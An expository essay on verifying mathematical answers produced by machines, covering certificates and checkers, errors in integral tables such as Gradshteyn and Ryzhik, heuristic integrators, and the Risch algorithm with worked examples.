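# When a machine's mathematical answer can be checked rather than trusted

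## What checking an answer means

Some computer programs answer a mathematical question by looking the answer up in a table. Others search by rules of thumb or run an algorithm proved correct for every question of its kind. Neural networks trained on examples now produce answers and whole proofs. All of these methods can go wrong, since a table can contain a misprint, a program can have a bug, and a network can produce a fluent argument for something false. Someone who receives an answer can try to judge how reliable its source is, or can test the answer itself. Testing is much safer, and it is practical when an answer is easier to check than to find.

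Anyone with pencil and paper can check in minutes that 193707721 × 761838257287 equals 2^67 − 1, or 147573952589676412927. But nobody could name these factors until October 1903, when Frank Nelson Cole presented them to the American Mathematical Society in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903). He first sifted candidate factors up to sixteen million and found nothing. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², because any such difference splits into (x − y)(x + y). He used arguments about remainders to narrow the possible values of x, and more sifting left one candidate, which gave 381015982504² − 380822274783². Subtracting and adding the two bases gives the factors. The only source for the story that this took him "three years of Sundays" is the mathematician Eric Temple Bell. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, warns that historians tend to distrust Bell,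 though he too thinks the computation must have been long.

The *solver* is whatever produces the answer, in this case Cole with his sieves. The *checker* is a separate procedure that accepts or rejects the answer, in this case a person multiplying the two factors. A *certificate* is extra data that comes with an answer and lets a checker confirm it without repeating the search. If the answer is only "composite" (not prime), the two factors are its certificate. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false answer, or does so only with a stated small probability. Even a sound checker relies on things it doesn't check, such as the digits of 2^67 − 1 and the rules of long multiplication. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an accepted answer to be right: software, hardware, axioms and the interpretation of the question.

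An earlier answer to the same problem came without a certificate. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had announced that, by his calculations, 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite. Cole supposed that Lucas had used his own primality test, which determines whether a number is prime without finding its factors. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1 but wrong about 2^89 − 1, which is prime. Readers could not tell which result was correct without redoing the calculations. If they had insisted on factors, the false claim would have failed at once, because 2^89 − 1 has no factors other than 1 and itself.

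The multiplication in Cole's certificate proves that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but it doesn't establish his further claim that the two factors are prime.

### Yes answers and no answers

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this number composite?", whose yes answers have short certificates. More exactly, a type of question belongs to NP if there are a checker V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x of length n, the true answer is yes exactly when V accepts the pair (x, w) for some certificate w of length at most p(n). V must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition does not specify how to find w.

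Satisfiability is the standard example. The problem is to decide whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some assignment of values. An assignment that works is a certificate, because the checker only has to substitute the values. A no answer means that every assignment fails. Listing all the failures would prove this, but with 100 variables the list would have more than 10^30 entries. Questions whose *no* answers have short certificates form a class called co-NP. Most researchers expect co-NP to differ from NP, though nobody has proved it, and the textbook chapter *Interactive Proofs* reports the usual view that an unsatisfiable formula need not have a certificate of polynomial size.

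Some "no" answers also have short certificates, though it may take a theorem to supply them. *Combination and certification of proof tools* (Harrison, 2013) compares two cases. To prove that 2^32 + 1 is not prime, it is enough to write it as 641 × 6700417. It is less obvious how to certify that a number is prime. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate, based on the factors of the number just below it, and Harrison's proof software uses a refinement due to Pocklington. Suppose n − 1 = qr with q² ≥ n. If some number a satisfies a^(n−1) ≡ 1 (mod n), and if for every prime p dividing q the number a^((n−1)/p) − 1 has no factor in common with n, then n is prime.

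The factor 641 is a convenient test case. Since n − 1 = 640 = 128 × 5, let q = 128 and a = 3. The only prime dividing 128 is 2, so the checker only has to compute 3^320, keeping only remainders on division by 641. Eight squarings and one multiplication give −1. It follows that 3^640 ≡ 1 and that 3^320 − 1 ≡ −2, which has no factor in common with 641 because 641 is odd. This proves that 641 is prime without trying any divisors. Trying divisors would be quicker for a number this small, but it is hopeless for a number of several hundred digits, while the certificate stays short.

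When no short certificate is available, even the people who did the computation may hesitate to trust the result. Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, describes two computer searches. The first, in 1966, refuted a conjecture of Euler's by finding that 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5, which a patient person can verify by hand. The second, which Clement Lam and colleagues finished in 1989 after about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer, found that there is no projective plane of order 10, which would be a certain arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines. Lam would not call the result a proof because programming mistakes are so easy to make, and nobody had verified it independently when Hales wrote. Some satisfiability solvers now produce a proof when they answer no, but Harrison observes that checking the proof can take longer than finding it.

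A machine can still answer such questions correctly. A *decision procedure* is an algorithm that halts with a correct yes or no for every question in a stated class. Trying every assignment is a decision procedure for satisfiability, though a very slow one. But this guarantee covers only the algorithm. A program may implement the algorithm incorrectly, or a particular run may go wrong, and a yes or no alone doesn't show whether either has happened.

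### Checking one answer instead of the whole program

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it solves the problem it is meant to solve. A problem set for the University of Washington's *CSE 531* starts from that fact and moves to the weaker goal of checking a program only on the given input.

Blum and Kannan (1995) developed the theory of such checkers in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. Suppose a program P, meant to compute a function f, returns P(x) on input x. The checker may use randomness and may run P on as many other inputs as its time allows. If P is correct on every input, the checker must accept P(x) with high probability. If P(x) is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability, however P behaves on other inputs. If P(x) is correct but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. The Washington version sets the two thresholds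 at 2/3 and 1/3, and repeating the test and taking a majority vote makes the probability of error as small as desired.

Their method can work without a certificate, as in their checker for graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the names of the points. Suppose the program P reports that G and H are not isomorphic. The checker picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its points, and runs P on the shuffled graph together with G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct P reports that this pair is isomorphic exactly when the checker picked G. If G and H are isomorphic, a shuffled G is indistinguishable from a shuffled H, so P's reports agree with the checker's pick only half the time. The probability that a false report of "not isomorphic" passes twenty rounds is about one in a million.

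Random tests take little computation for other problems too. To check a claimed matrix product C = AB, a checker can pick a random column v of zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so ten independent tries all miss the error less than once in a thousand. For matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) reports 0.65 seconds to compute the product and 0.01 seconds for a dedicated check, compared with 2.89 seconds for a check using a generic protocol for verifying computations. Dedicated checks like this test the result, however the solver reached it, so they also catch errors caused by bugs in the solver's code. They leave a small, known chance of error. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) groups probabilistic proofs with the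 algorithms it describes as "always fast, probably correct".

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, give the solver more of the work. A certifying algorithm returns, with each output y for an input x, a witness w (their word for a certificate), and a simple checker accepts or rejects the triple (x, y, w). Their first example is two-colouring, which means painting every point of a graph red or blue so that each edge joins a red point to a blue one. An ordinary program answers yes or no to whether this is possible. A certifying program returns the colouring if there is one, and otherwise an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of edges. In a ring of five points, if the first is red, the second must be blue, the third red, the fourth blue and the fifth red, but the fifth is joined to the first. Every odd ring fails in the same way, so no graph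 that contains one can be two-coloured. To verify a "no", the checker only has to confirm that the listed edges exist, that they form a closed loop, and that their number is odd.

It is also a theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. Whoever writes the solver needs this theorem, because it guarantees that there will always be a certificate to return, but the user does not need to know it. Producing the certificate also takes little computation. The program colours outward from a starting point and records which neighbour gave each point its colour. If an edge ends up with the same colour at both ends, the program traces both ends back to where their trails meet, and the two trails and that edge form the odd cycle.

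Mehlhorn and Näher came to certifying algorithms through a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In version 2.0, the test for whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossings gave the wrong answer for some graphs that can. The next version returned certificates, but at first this made the test far slower, with a running time that grew as the square of the input size instead of in proportion to it. Finding a certifying version as fast as the original took some time. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but also of problems with fast solvers and no equally fast certifying one. They say inventing certificates is still something of an art. If the checker rejects an output, the answer may still be correct, because the fault may lie only in the witness, but the user discards both.

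### Three ways to treat an answer from Maple

Most mathematical software does not provide certificates. A *computer algebra system*, such as Maple or Mathematica, manipulates formulas exactly and is fast and easy to use, but the user has to take its answers on trust. A *proof assistant* lets people write statements and proofs in a form that a program can check step by step, but it tends to be slow and laborious to use. In the 1990s, John Harrison and Laurent Théry connected a proof assistant called HOL to Maple, so that HOL could send it questions. *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems* (Harrison, 1994) lists three options for what HOL should do with the replies.

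If HOL accepted Maple's answers without checking them, its theorems would be no more reliable than Maple, which at the time gave 0 for the integral of √(x²) from −1 to 1. The right value is 1, because √(x²) is the absolute value of x. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk later got two values for another integral, 0.41 and 1.97, depending on whether Maple integrated before or after they set a parameter to 1.

HOL could instead trust Maple partially and tag the theorem with the source of the result. The tag shows a later reader what to doubt, but it doesn't make the answer right. *Towards justifying computer algebra algorithms in Isabelle/HOL*, a thesis on the proof assistant Isabelle, warns that uncertified procedures can drastically increase how much a user has to trust.

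HOL could instead check the answer without assuming that Maple is right. Harrison's example is the integral of sin³u from 0 to t, for which Maple gives −⅓ sin²t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔. HOL can differentiate that formula by its own rules, but neither program simplifies the result to sin³t. So Harrison writes x for sin t and y for cos t, and has Maple factorise the difference between the derivative and sin³t. Maple returns −⅔x(x² + y² − 1), which HOL confirms by multiplying it out. The bracket is zero because sin²t + cos²t = 1, so the derivative equals sin³t. Maple did the two hard steps, integrating and factorising, but HOL checked both results, so the theorem doesn't depend on trusting Maple.

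Harrison and Théry (1998), in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, turned this into a general method by separating the search for a solution from the check, and they related the separation to NP. Where this method applies, it is the best of the three options. In his 2013 survey, Harrison gave factorisation and indefinite integrals as examples of easy cases and definite integrals as an example of much harder ones. He left the question of which algorithms allow their results to be checked efficiently as a major research challenge.

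### What the check rests on

A checker is a program too, and may have bugs. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) addresses this problem with a formal proof that the checker is correct. Such a proof is realistic because checkers are usually much smaller than the solvers whose work they check.

Other parts of the trusted base are easier to overlook. A program that searches a sorted list for a number z can certify that z is absent by giving two neighbouring entries, one smaller than z and one larger. McConnell and colleagues use this case to show how a certificate can depend on a precondition: the two entries prove the claim only if the list is sorted, and confirming that takes far longer than the search. The problem can also be misread. In *Sketchpad* (2026), a small vision-language model does algebra by calling certified arithmetic procedures, which follow fixed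 tables. A theorem in the paper shows that, when every call returns what its table dictates, a wrong final answer can come only from a wrong table, a wrong transcription of the problem or of an earlier result, or a wrong program for combining the results. The certificate rules out only the wrong table, so a model that miscopies a minus sign will get a certified answer to a different problem.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) connected this kind of software with AI safety through the idea of an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people judge the work of AI systems that know more or work faster than they do. A certificate with a sound checker is the simplest case, because it lets users accept the output of a program they could not understand.

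How far to accept any solver's answer depends on exactly what the claim is, what certificate could come with it, and what the check itself relies on.

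## Answers from tables and heuristic search

Before computers could integrate, people looked up integrals in tables. A *definite* integral is the area under a curve between two limits. An *indefinite* integral is an *antiderivative*, a function whose derivative is the given function. The best-known table of both, by Gradshteyn and Ryzhik, began as a Russian book by Ryzhik alone and reached its eighth edition in 2015. Its entries come without certificates. Some cite an older book, and the reader has to trust that book, whoever copied from it, and the typesetter.

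### How tables go wrong

Entry 3.248(1) gives the integral of x^(p−1)/√(1 + x^c) from zero to infinity. The formula once printed there repeated a mistake from a nineteenth-century table by David Bierens de Haan. With p = 1 and c = 4, the function being integrated is 1/√(1 + x⁴), and the formula gives 0.707, which is too small. The curve starts at height 1 and falls to 1/√2, or about 0.707, only at x = 1, so the area between 0 and 1 is already more than 0.707. Substituting 1/x for x shows that the area from 1 to infinity equals the area from 0 to 1.

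Moll (2007), in *The integrals in Gradshteyn and Ryzhik. Part 6*, derives the correct formula from the beta function B(a, b), the integral of x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. The substitution t = x/(1 − x) turns this into the integral of t^(a−1)/(1 + t)^(a+b) from 0 to infinity. Replacing t by x^c and choosing a = p/c and a + b = ½ then gives the entry's integrand, so its integral is (1/c)·B(p/c, ½ − p/c). For the example, this is ¼·B(¼, ¼), or about 1.854.

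An older table is sometimes correct where a newer one is wrong. In the 1965 edition, entries 3.411(19) and 3.411(20) had an ascending factorial where a binomial coefficient belonged. Muhlhaus (1971), in *Table Errata*, traces this error to a publication by Lindman and notes that Bierens de Haan had printed both formulas correctly. Agreement between two tables is weak evidence that a formula is right, since both may have been copied from the same source.

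González, Moll and Sacanamboy (2026), in *The integrals in Gradshteyn and Ryzhik. Part 35*, describe three other ways errors get in. One is that a condition gets lost. Entry 3.257, which goes back to a paper by Liouville, gave a formula without b for the integral of ((ax + b/x)² + c)^(−p−1) from zero to infinity. With a = c = 1 and p = 0, the formula gives π/2, about 1.571, whatever b is. That is correct for b = −1, but for b = 1 the integral is π/(2√5), about 0.702. The formula holds only for negative b, which the entry didn't mention.

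Another error is a typing slip in entry 3.248.5, where someone left out an exponent 3 under the inner of two nested square roots. The table gave the value as π/(2√6), about 0.641, but the integral as printed is about 0.666. A rough sketch of the curve would not reveal a difference that small.

The last is a confusion of names. The error function, erf, and the probability integral, Φ, are both areas under a bell curve, but with different scales. González and colleagues define them so that Φ(x) = ½·erf(x/√2), which makes Φ about 0.341 and erf about 0.843 at x = 1. The table treats the two as equal, and González and colleagues correct a series of entries for this reason, some of which are still in the eighth edition. But whether such an entry is wrong depends on which definition of Φ the reader uses. Veestraeten (2015), in *Some remarks, generalizations and misprints in the integrals in Gradshteyn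 and Ryzhik*, takes Φ to mean the error function and on that reading finds entry 8.250.7 correct.

Veestraeten's corrections run to several pages, and many concern the conditions under which a formula holds. Some conditions are missing or too weak, so the table gives formulas for cases where they fail. Others are stricter than necessary. Entry 6.686.5, for instance, requires two parameters to be positive, though they only need to be nonzero. The restriction came with the formula from a table of Bessel transforms, where one of the parameters is positive by definition. An overly strict condition never produces a wrong value, but it may lead a reader to give up on a formula that applies.

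According to Adams, Gottliebsen and colleagues, in *VSDITLU*, Klerer and Grossman showed in 1968 that every table of integrals then current contained a small number of errors, mostly typographical. Adams and colleagues add that makers of mathematical tables sometimes planted errors to foil copyists. Errors have persisted through half a century of corrections. Wolfram Research's *Errors in the Integral Tables of Gradshteyn and Ryzhik* lists mistakes found using Mathematica in the fourth edition, and Zwillinger's (2019) *Errata for Tables of Integrals, Series, and Products (8th edition)* takes 21 pages to list those in the eighth. González and colleagues suspect that "there is no table of integrals without errors".

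Any single entry is still probably right, and a numerical estimate of the area will reveal most errors for one set of parameter values. Finding where a formula stops being valid is much harder, because the formula can match the estimate at every value someone tries and fail just beyond them.

### Looking up by machine

A reader who doesn't find an integral in a table has learned very little. Perhaps nobody has tabulated it, or the table may list it in a different form. Chen points out that, because there are so many possible changes of variable, an integral may not look like the entry that covers it.

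Programs make the search faster and more thorough. Joel Moses wrote an early one, ITALU, at MIT in the 1960s. *Searching Techniques for Integral Tables*, by Einwohner and Fateman, describes a later program that held around 700 entries and took an average of 2.8 milliseconds per request on a 1990s workstation. The program describes each integrand by a series of keys, from the outermost operation inwards. For √(log(cos x)) the keys are "square root", "square root of a logarithm", "square root of a logarithm of a cosine", and "square root of a logarithm of a cosine of x". Each key leads to a list of entries, and the program keeps only those that appear on every list so far. If none are left, the integral is not in the table, so the program can often stop before reading the whole integrand. For a product, it starts with the rarest factor, since a Bessel function, for example, rules out more entries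 than a power of x does.

Even then, the program can wrongly report that an integral is not in the table. Suppose the table has the integral of x^a·e^(−x) from zero to infinity, for a general constant a, and someone asks for x³·e^(−x). The program classifies x^a as a "constant power" and x³ as a "whole-number power", so it would report the second as absent although the first covers it. Einwohner and Fateman avoid this by storing an entry for each kind of power, with the answer Γ(a + 1) for the first and n! for the second, but this only works for cases that somebody foresaw.

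They also expected errors in the entries, mainly missing restrictions on the parameters. Adams and colleagues designed a table in which every entry would have a proof. Each entry lists several answers, the conditions under which each holds, and a certificate to help the proof assistant PVS confirm them. For example, the integral of 1/(cos d + 2x) from l to m, with both limits above 3, matches an entry for 1/(p + qx) that has five cases. PVS proves that three cannot occur, since cos d lies between −1 and 1. The remaining two give zero when l = m and a logarithm otherwise.

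The same entry, as printed in the paper without its certificate, is missing a condition. It marks the integral as undefined when 1/(p + qx) becomes infinite at one of the limits of integration, but not when this happens between them. For the integral of 1/x from −1 to 1, the entry gives log 1 − log 1 = 0, but this integral has no value under the definition that Adams and colleagues adopt. Trying to prove the entry would have revealed the missing condition, because the proof needs the integrand to be continuous between the limits.

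### Searching for an antiderivative

Students usually rewrite an integral until it becomes one they recognize, rather than relying on a table alone. James Slagle programmed a computer to do this for his doctorate at MIT in 1961 and called the program SAINT, for Symbolic Automatic Integrator.

SAINT first compares the integrand with a built-in list of standard forms. If none fits, it applies transformations that nearly always help, such as taking a constant outside the integral or splitting a sum into separate integrals. It then tries heuristic transformations, which may not help, such as substituting a new variable, rewriting trigonometric functions or integrating by parts. Each transformation replaces the goal with one or more subgoals, which form a tree. The program must solve every part of a split sum, but needs only one successful approach when it has several for the same integral. It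 estimates how hard the open subgoals are, partly from how deeply their functions are nested, and works on the easiest first.

Slagle's best-known example is x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2). The substitution x = sin y turns it into sin⁴y/cos⁴y. There are then at least two ways to continue. One is to substitute z = tan(y/2), which leads to 32z⁴/((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴), and that looks worse than the original. The other is to write the integrand as tan⁴y and substitute z = tan y, which leaves z⁴/(1 + z²). Dividing out gives z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²), a sum of three easy pieces with antiderivatives z³/3, −z and arctan z. Undoing the substitutions produces

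arcsin x + x³/(3(1 − x²)^(3/2)) − x/√(1 − x²).

SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT examinations. An answer from such a program is better founded than a table entry because the program builds it from rules of calculus. The answer is correct if the rules are correct, the code applies them properly, and every condition holds at each step. In the example, the program has to replace √(1 − sin²y) with cos y, which is valid only where cos y is not negative. As with tables, a dropped condition is a common cause of wrong answers.

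When a heuristic program fails, it has only run out of methods to try, and an answer may still exist. The two examination problems that SAINT could not solve presumably had answers, since examiners had set them.

Moses's own integration program, SIN (for Symbolic Integrator), followed in 1967 and did much less searching. It first tested whether the integrand was, up to a constant, some simple function of u(x) multiplied by the derivative of u. The integrand x·e^(x²) passes this test with u = x², which immediately gives the answer ½e^(x²). If the test failed, SIN chose a particular method based on features of the integrand and kept to it. It used a more general method only when both of these steps had failed. Moses thought that knowing which method suits a problem was more useful than exploring many.

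Rubi, short for Rule-Based Integration, takes this idea much further. It arranges about 6,700 rules in a decision tree, and the form of the integrand determines which rule it applies next. Its developers test it on 72,401 integrals from textbooks and reference works, and it fails to evaluate only 134 of them, or about one in 540. Rubi's *Integration Test Results* lists each deficient answer, from Rubi or from the built-in integrators of Mathematica and Maple, next to the best known antiderivative. But the rules and the tests both come from the kinds of integral that people have already studied.

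### Reading a list of derivatives backwards

Measuring how often such programs miss an answer requires integrals that are known to have one. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (Desmond, 2026) produces them by differentiation, which, unlike integration, is mechanical. Desmond listed every function that a given set of operations can build with a limited number of symbols, more than a million distinct functions, and differentiated each one. Each function and its derivative form an entry in a table of integrals, because if the derivative of F is f, then F is an antiderivative of f. To match functions written in different ways, he compared their numerical values at 60 points.

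Desmond's lists cover only small expressions. He counts each operation, variable and constant as one symbol, so (a + x)² has a size of four, and his lists stop at sizes between eight and ten. Within those limits they are nearly exhaustive, and they include many functions that a textbook author would be unlikely to think of.

One of his five sets of operations includes powers, roots, exponentials and logarithms. He gave 49,538 integrands from this set to several computer algebra systems. SymPy, a free system that combines part of the Risch algorithm (a decision procedure for integration) with heuristics, failed on 2,431 of them, or 4.9%. Mathematica failed on 2,049. Every integrand in the test has an antiderivative already in the catalogue, and SymPy usually failed within seconds, without running out of time, so a quick failure doesn't show that no antiderivative exists.

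Both systems failed on 503 of the integrals. After more attempts with longer time limits and other settings, both still failed on 232. Rubi solved none of these, while FriCAS, which has the most complete open-source implementation of the Risch algorithm, solved 218. Desmond had picked these 232 because two other systems could not do them, so Rubi's score is consistent with its record on its own tests. But it does mean that users cannot use a success rate measured on textbook problems to interpret a failure on an unusual one.

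Across the four sets of operations that he put through the full comparison, three integrals defeated all six systems he tried: SymPy, Mathematica, Rubi, FriCAS, Maxima and Giac. The simplest has the integrand

((2x + 1)e^x + 1) / (2√(x + e^(−x))),

and its antiderivative is e^x·√(x + e^(−x)). The product rule confirms this in a few lines. Differentiating gives e^x·√(x + e^(−x)) + e^x(1 − e^(−x))/(2√(x + e^(−x))). Over the common denominator the numerator is 2e^x(x + e^(−x)) + e^x − 1, or 2xe^x + 2 + e^x − 1, which is (2x + 1)e^x + 1.

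A program might get stuck because the obvious substitution, u = x + e^(−x), leaves the factor e^x outside the root, and that factor has no simple form in terms of u. The other two integrals also combine a square root with exponentials or with x^x. Desmond doesn't think they are fundamentally hard. He says that a person can guess the antiderivatives with a little trial and error, and that large language models can find them too.

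His catalogue solves only 184 of Rubi's 72,401 test problems, mostly because the rest need longer formulas or other functions. But it does solve two of the 134 problems that Rubi fails to solve. One is x^(−2−1/x)·(1 − log x), whose antiderivative is just −x^(−1/x).

The paper also shows how easy it is to read too much into a function's absence from a catalogue of derivatives. As a test of the method, Desmond names five integrands that, he says, have no elementary antiderivative, meaning none built from constants and x by arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms. He reports that all five are "correctly absent" from his catalogue. But one of them, e^(√x), does have an elementary antiderivative, 2(√x − 1)e^(√x). The catalogue probably misses it because the formula takes too many symbols. Another of the five, e^(x²), has no elementary antiderivative, but we know this from a theorem, and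 a longer catalogue would not have proved it.

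## Answers from decision procedures

A decision procedure can reliably return "no", which a catalogue of derivatives can't. Geddes explains in *Algorithms for Indefinite and Definite Integration in Maple* that when such an algorithm returns "no", it has constructed a proof that no antiderivative of the stated kind exists.

For a long time mathematicians doubted that integration had such a procedure. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1916 that "there is reason to suppose that no such method can be given". Robert Risch proved him wrong with an algorithm he described in a series of reports between 1968 and 1970 (Bronstein, 1998, *Symbolic Integration Tutorial*).

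### Liouville's theorem

Risch built on a theorem that Joseph Liouville proved in the 1830s. Take a collection of functions that contains the integrand f and is closed under arithmetic and differentiation. If f has an elementary antiderivative, then

f = v′ + c₁·u₁′/u₁ + … + cₖ·uₖ′/uₖ,

where the c's are constants and the functions v and u₁, …, uₖ belong to the collection, except that the u's may involve some new constants. Integrating both sides gives the antiderivative v + c₁ log u₁ + … + cₖ log uₖ. So an elementary antiderivative needs only functions already available in the collection, plus constant multiples of new logarithms.

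The reason, roughly, is that most functions don't disappear when differentiated. The derivative of an exponential still contains that exponential, and the same is true of a root, so if the antiderivative contained a new exponential or root, the integrand would too. A logarithm can disappear, because the derivative of log u is u′/u, but only if it appears as a constant multiple. The derivative of (log u)², for example, still contains log u.

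Trigonometric functions fit the theorem when rewritten using complex numbers. For instance, the antiderivative of 1/(1 + x²) is arctan x, which is a combination of log(1 − ix) and log(1 + ix). The theorem also has to allow new constants, because the antiderivative of 1/(x² − 2) is (√2/4)·(log(x − √2) − log(x + √2)), and √2 doesn't appear in the integrand.

### The Risch algorithm

Liouville's theorem gives the form of the answer, and the Risch algorithm determines whether any function of that form is an antiderivative. The algorithm begins by arranging the functions in the integrand as a tower. The bottom layer contains the rational functions, which are quotients of polynomials in x. Each layer above adds one exponential, logarithm or root of a function from the layers below. The function log(log x) needs two extra layers, one for t₁ = log x and one for t₂ = log t₁.

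A new exponential or logarithm has to be independent of the functions already included. Once e^(x²) is included, for example, e^(2x²) adds nothing, because it is the square of e^(x²). Similarly, e^(½ log x) equals √x. The program must find all such relations before it starts.

For a tower of exponentials and logarithms without roots, the algorithm treats the integrand as a quotient of polynomials in the top function, t. It first uses integration by parts to remove repeated factors from the denominator. Then, to find the logarithms in the integral of the remaining fraction, it computes a polynomial whose roots are the coefficients c in Liouville's formula. If any root is not a constant, the integral is not elementary.

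Geddes illustrates this test with 1/log x. If t = log x, then t′ = 1/x, so 1/t = x·t′/t. The coefficient of t′/t is x, which is not a constant, so 1/log x has no elementary antiderivative. For 1/(x log x), the coefficient is 1, so the antiderivative is log(log x).

The remaining part is a polynomial in t, which may include negative powers if t is an exponential. The algorithm compares the coefficients of each power of t on the two sides of Liouville's formula. Each comparison produces a problem one layer down, and the algorithm calls itself until it reaches the rational functions, which always have elementary antiderivatives. For log(log x), this gives x·log(log x) minus the integral of 1/log x. Since the second integral isn't elementary, the original isn't either.

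If t is an exponential e^u, the problem one layer down is a differential equation, R′ + n·u′·R = A, where A is the coefficient of tⁿ in the integrand and R is the unknown coefficient in the antiderivative. Bronstein points out that this equation is easier to solve than the original integral, even though it may look harder, because the algorithm only has to look for R in the lower layers.

### Two integrals worked in full

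For e^(x²), the tower has one layer above the rational functions, t = e^(x²), and the integrand is t itself. The logarithms in Liouville's formula contribute nothing to the coefficient of t. An elementary antiderivative would therefore have to be R(x)·e^(x²) for some rational function R, up to a constant. The derivative of this product is (R′ + 2xR)·e^(x²), so R must satisfy

R′ + 2xR = 1.

Suppose R has a pole at a, a real or complex number where its denominator is zero. Near a, R grows like 1/(x − a)^m for some m ≥ 1, so R′ grows like 1/(x − a)^(m+1). The term 2xR grows no faster than 1/(x − a)^m, so it can't cancel R′. The left side would be infinite at a, while the right side is 1. So R has no poles and must be a polynomial.

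R can't be zero, because that would give 0 = 1. If R is a non-zero polynomial of degree d, then 2xR has degree d + 1 and R′ has a lower degree, so the left side has degree d + 1, which is at least one, while the right side has degree zero. So no R satisfies the equation, and e^(x²) has no elementary antiderivative. Given Liouville's theorem, a reader can check this proof without trusting any program.

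Now change the integrand to (2x² + 1)·e^(x²). The equation becomes

R′ + 2xR = 2x² + 1.

Again R must be a polynomial, since the right side has no poles. The right side has degree two, so R has degree one, say R = ax + b. Substituting gives 2ax² + 2bx + a = 2x² + 1, so a = 1 and b = 0. The antiderivative is x·e^(x²).

A heuristic program might well miss this. SAINT routinely split sums, which here would produce 2x²·e^(x²) and e^(x²). Neither has an elementary antiderivative, though their sum does.

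A "no" from the Risch algorithm means only that a function has no elementary antiderivative. For example, e^(−x²) has no elementary antiderivative, but it does have the antiderivative (√π/2)·erf(x). Geddes calls a bare "no" quite unsatisfactory for most practical purposes. In the 1980s, Cherry developed decision procedures that also allow the error function and the logarithmic integral in the answer, but Geddes knew of no such procedure for many other common special functions.

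### Where the programs fall short

Most of the difficulty comes from roots in the integrand. Because 1/√x and √x/x are the same function, a program must put the integrand in a standard form before "the denominator" has a definite meaning. Finding the logarithms is harder. If log u appears in the antiderivative, the integrand has a pole wherever u is zero or infinite, so the integrand's poles determine where the zeros and poles of u must be. For rational functions, some u always has the required zeros and poles, but when roots are involved there may be no such u, or there may be one only after the orders of all the zeros and poles are multiplied by some whole number.

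Bronstein's example is 1/(x√(1 − x³)). No u fits the original pattern or its double, but (√(1 − x³) − 1)/(√(1 − x³) + 1) fits the triple, and the antiderivative is one third of its logarithm. A program can't try multiples forever, so the algorithm repeats the calculation modulo a suitable prime, where some multiple always works. It then tests only that multiple in the original problem. The function x/√(1 − x³) looks similar but has no elementary antiderivative.

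According to MathWorld's *Risch Algorithm*, no computer algebra system fully implements the algorithm for integrands with roots. Blake's *A Generalisation of Goursat's Algorithm for Integration in Finite Terms* (2026) agrees and adds that even FriCAS, the most complete system, fails on some integrals that classical methods handle easily. The FriCAS developers write on their status page that, since a rewrite in 2014, the core of their integrator should be complete for integrands without roots, but that much of the algorithm for roots is missing. The Risch method in *SymbolicIntegration.jl*, a SciML package for the Julia language, does not handle roots. All three integrals on which Desmond's six systems failed also contain roots, and Desmond attributes FriCAS's failures to unfinished subroutines.

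Published descriptions of the algorithm have had gaps too. *Complete Reduction for Derivatives in a Transcendental Liouvillian Extension* (2026) credits Raab with supplying several components that were missing or incomplete in an earlier account, even for the case without roots.

The algorithm must also determine whether each constant that arises is zero. Suppose the integrand is c·e^(x²) with c = √(5 + 2√6) − √2 − √3. A program that treats c as non-zero will report that there is no elementary antiderivative. But (√2 + √3)² = 5 + 2√6, so c is zero and any constant is an antiderivative. Exact methods can settle this case because it involves only roots. Exponentials and logarithms make the problem much harder, and Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide whether every expression in a sufficiently rich class is zero. To find hidden relations among such constants, FriCAS relies on Schanuel's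 conjecture, an unproved statement about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. For some integrands, trusting a "no" from FriCAS therefore means trusting this conjecture as well.

### What "returned unevaluated" means

A system that finds no antiderivative often just prints the integral back. What this means depends on the system.

According to the FriCAS status page, the program signals an error if it reaches an unimplemented part of the algorithm, so an unevaluated integral amounts to a claim that no elementary antiderivative exists. FriCAS's *Symbolic Integration* (2007) shows old outputs of both kinds. The integral of √(sin x) comes back unevaluated, while the integral of √(1 − log(sin²x)) produces the error "implementation incomplete (constant residues)".

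Blake (2026) disagrees in *Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions in Mixed Towers*, writing that FriCAS's output does not distinguish a proof that an integral isn't elementary from a case the program doesn't cover. The error messages show that it does distinguish them at least some of the time. But the rule fails if even one unfinished branch doesn't raise an error. An unevaluated integral from FriCAS is good evidence that no elementary antiderivative exists, especially when the integrand has no roots, but it isn't a proof that anyone can inspect.

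An integral that SymPy leaves unevaluated may still have an elementary antiderivative. According to SymPy's *Symbolic integration*, the system uses the Risch–Norman method, a simplified and faster relative of the Risch algorithm that may miss an antiderivative. The method guesses a template for the answer with unknown coefficients, differentiates it, and solves the resulting linear equations. If they have no solution, the template may have been too small.

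Mathematica's failure to find an integral doesn't prove that no elementary one exists, either. Wolfram's *new methods for computing algebraic integrals* (2021) describes Mathematica's implementation of the case without roots as near-complete, but Mathematica combines that implementation with tables and pattern matching. It also missed 685 integrals in Desmond's trigonometric set, and other systems solved all of them.

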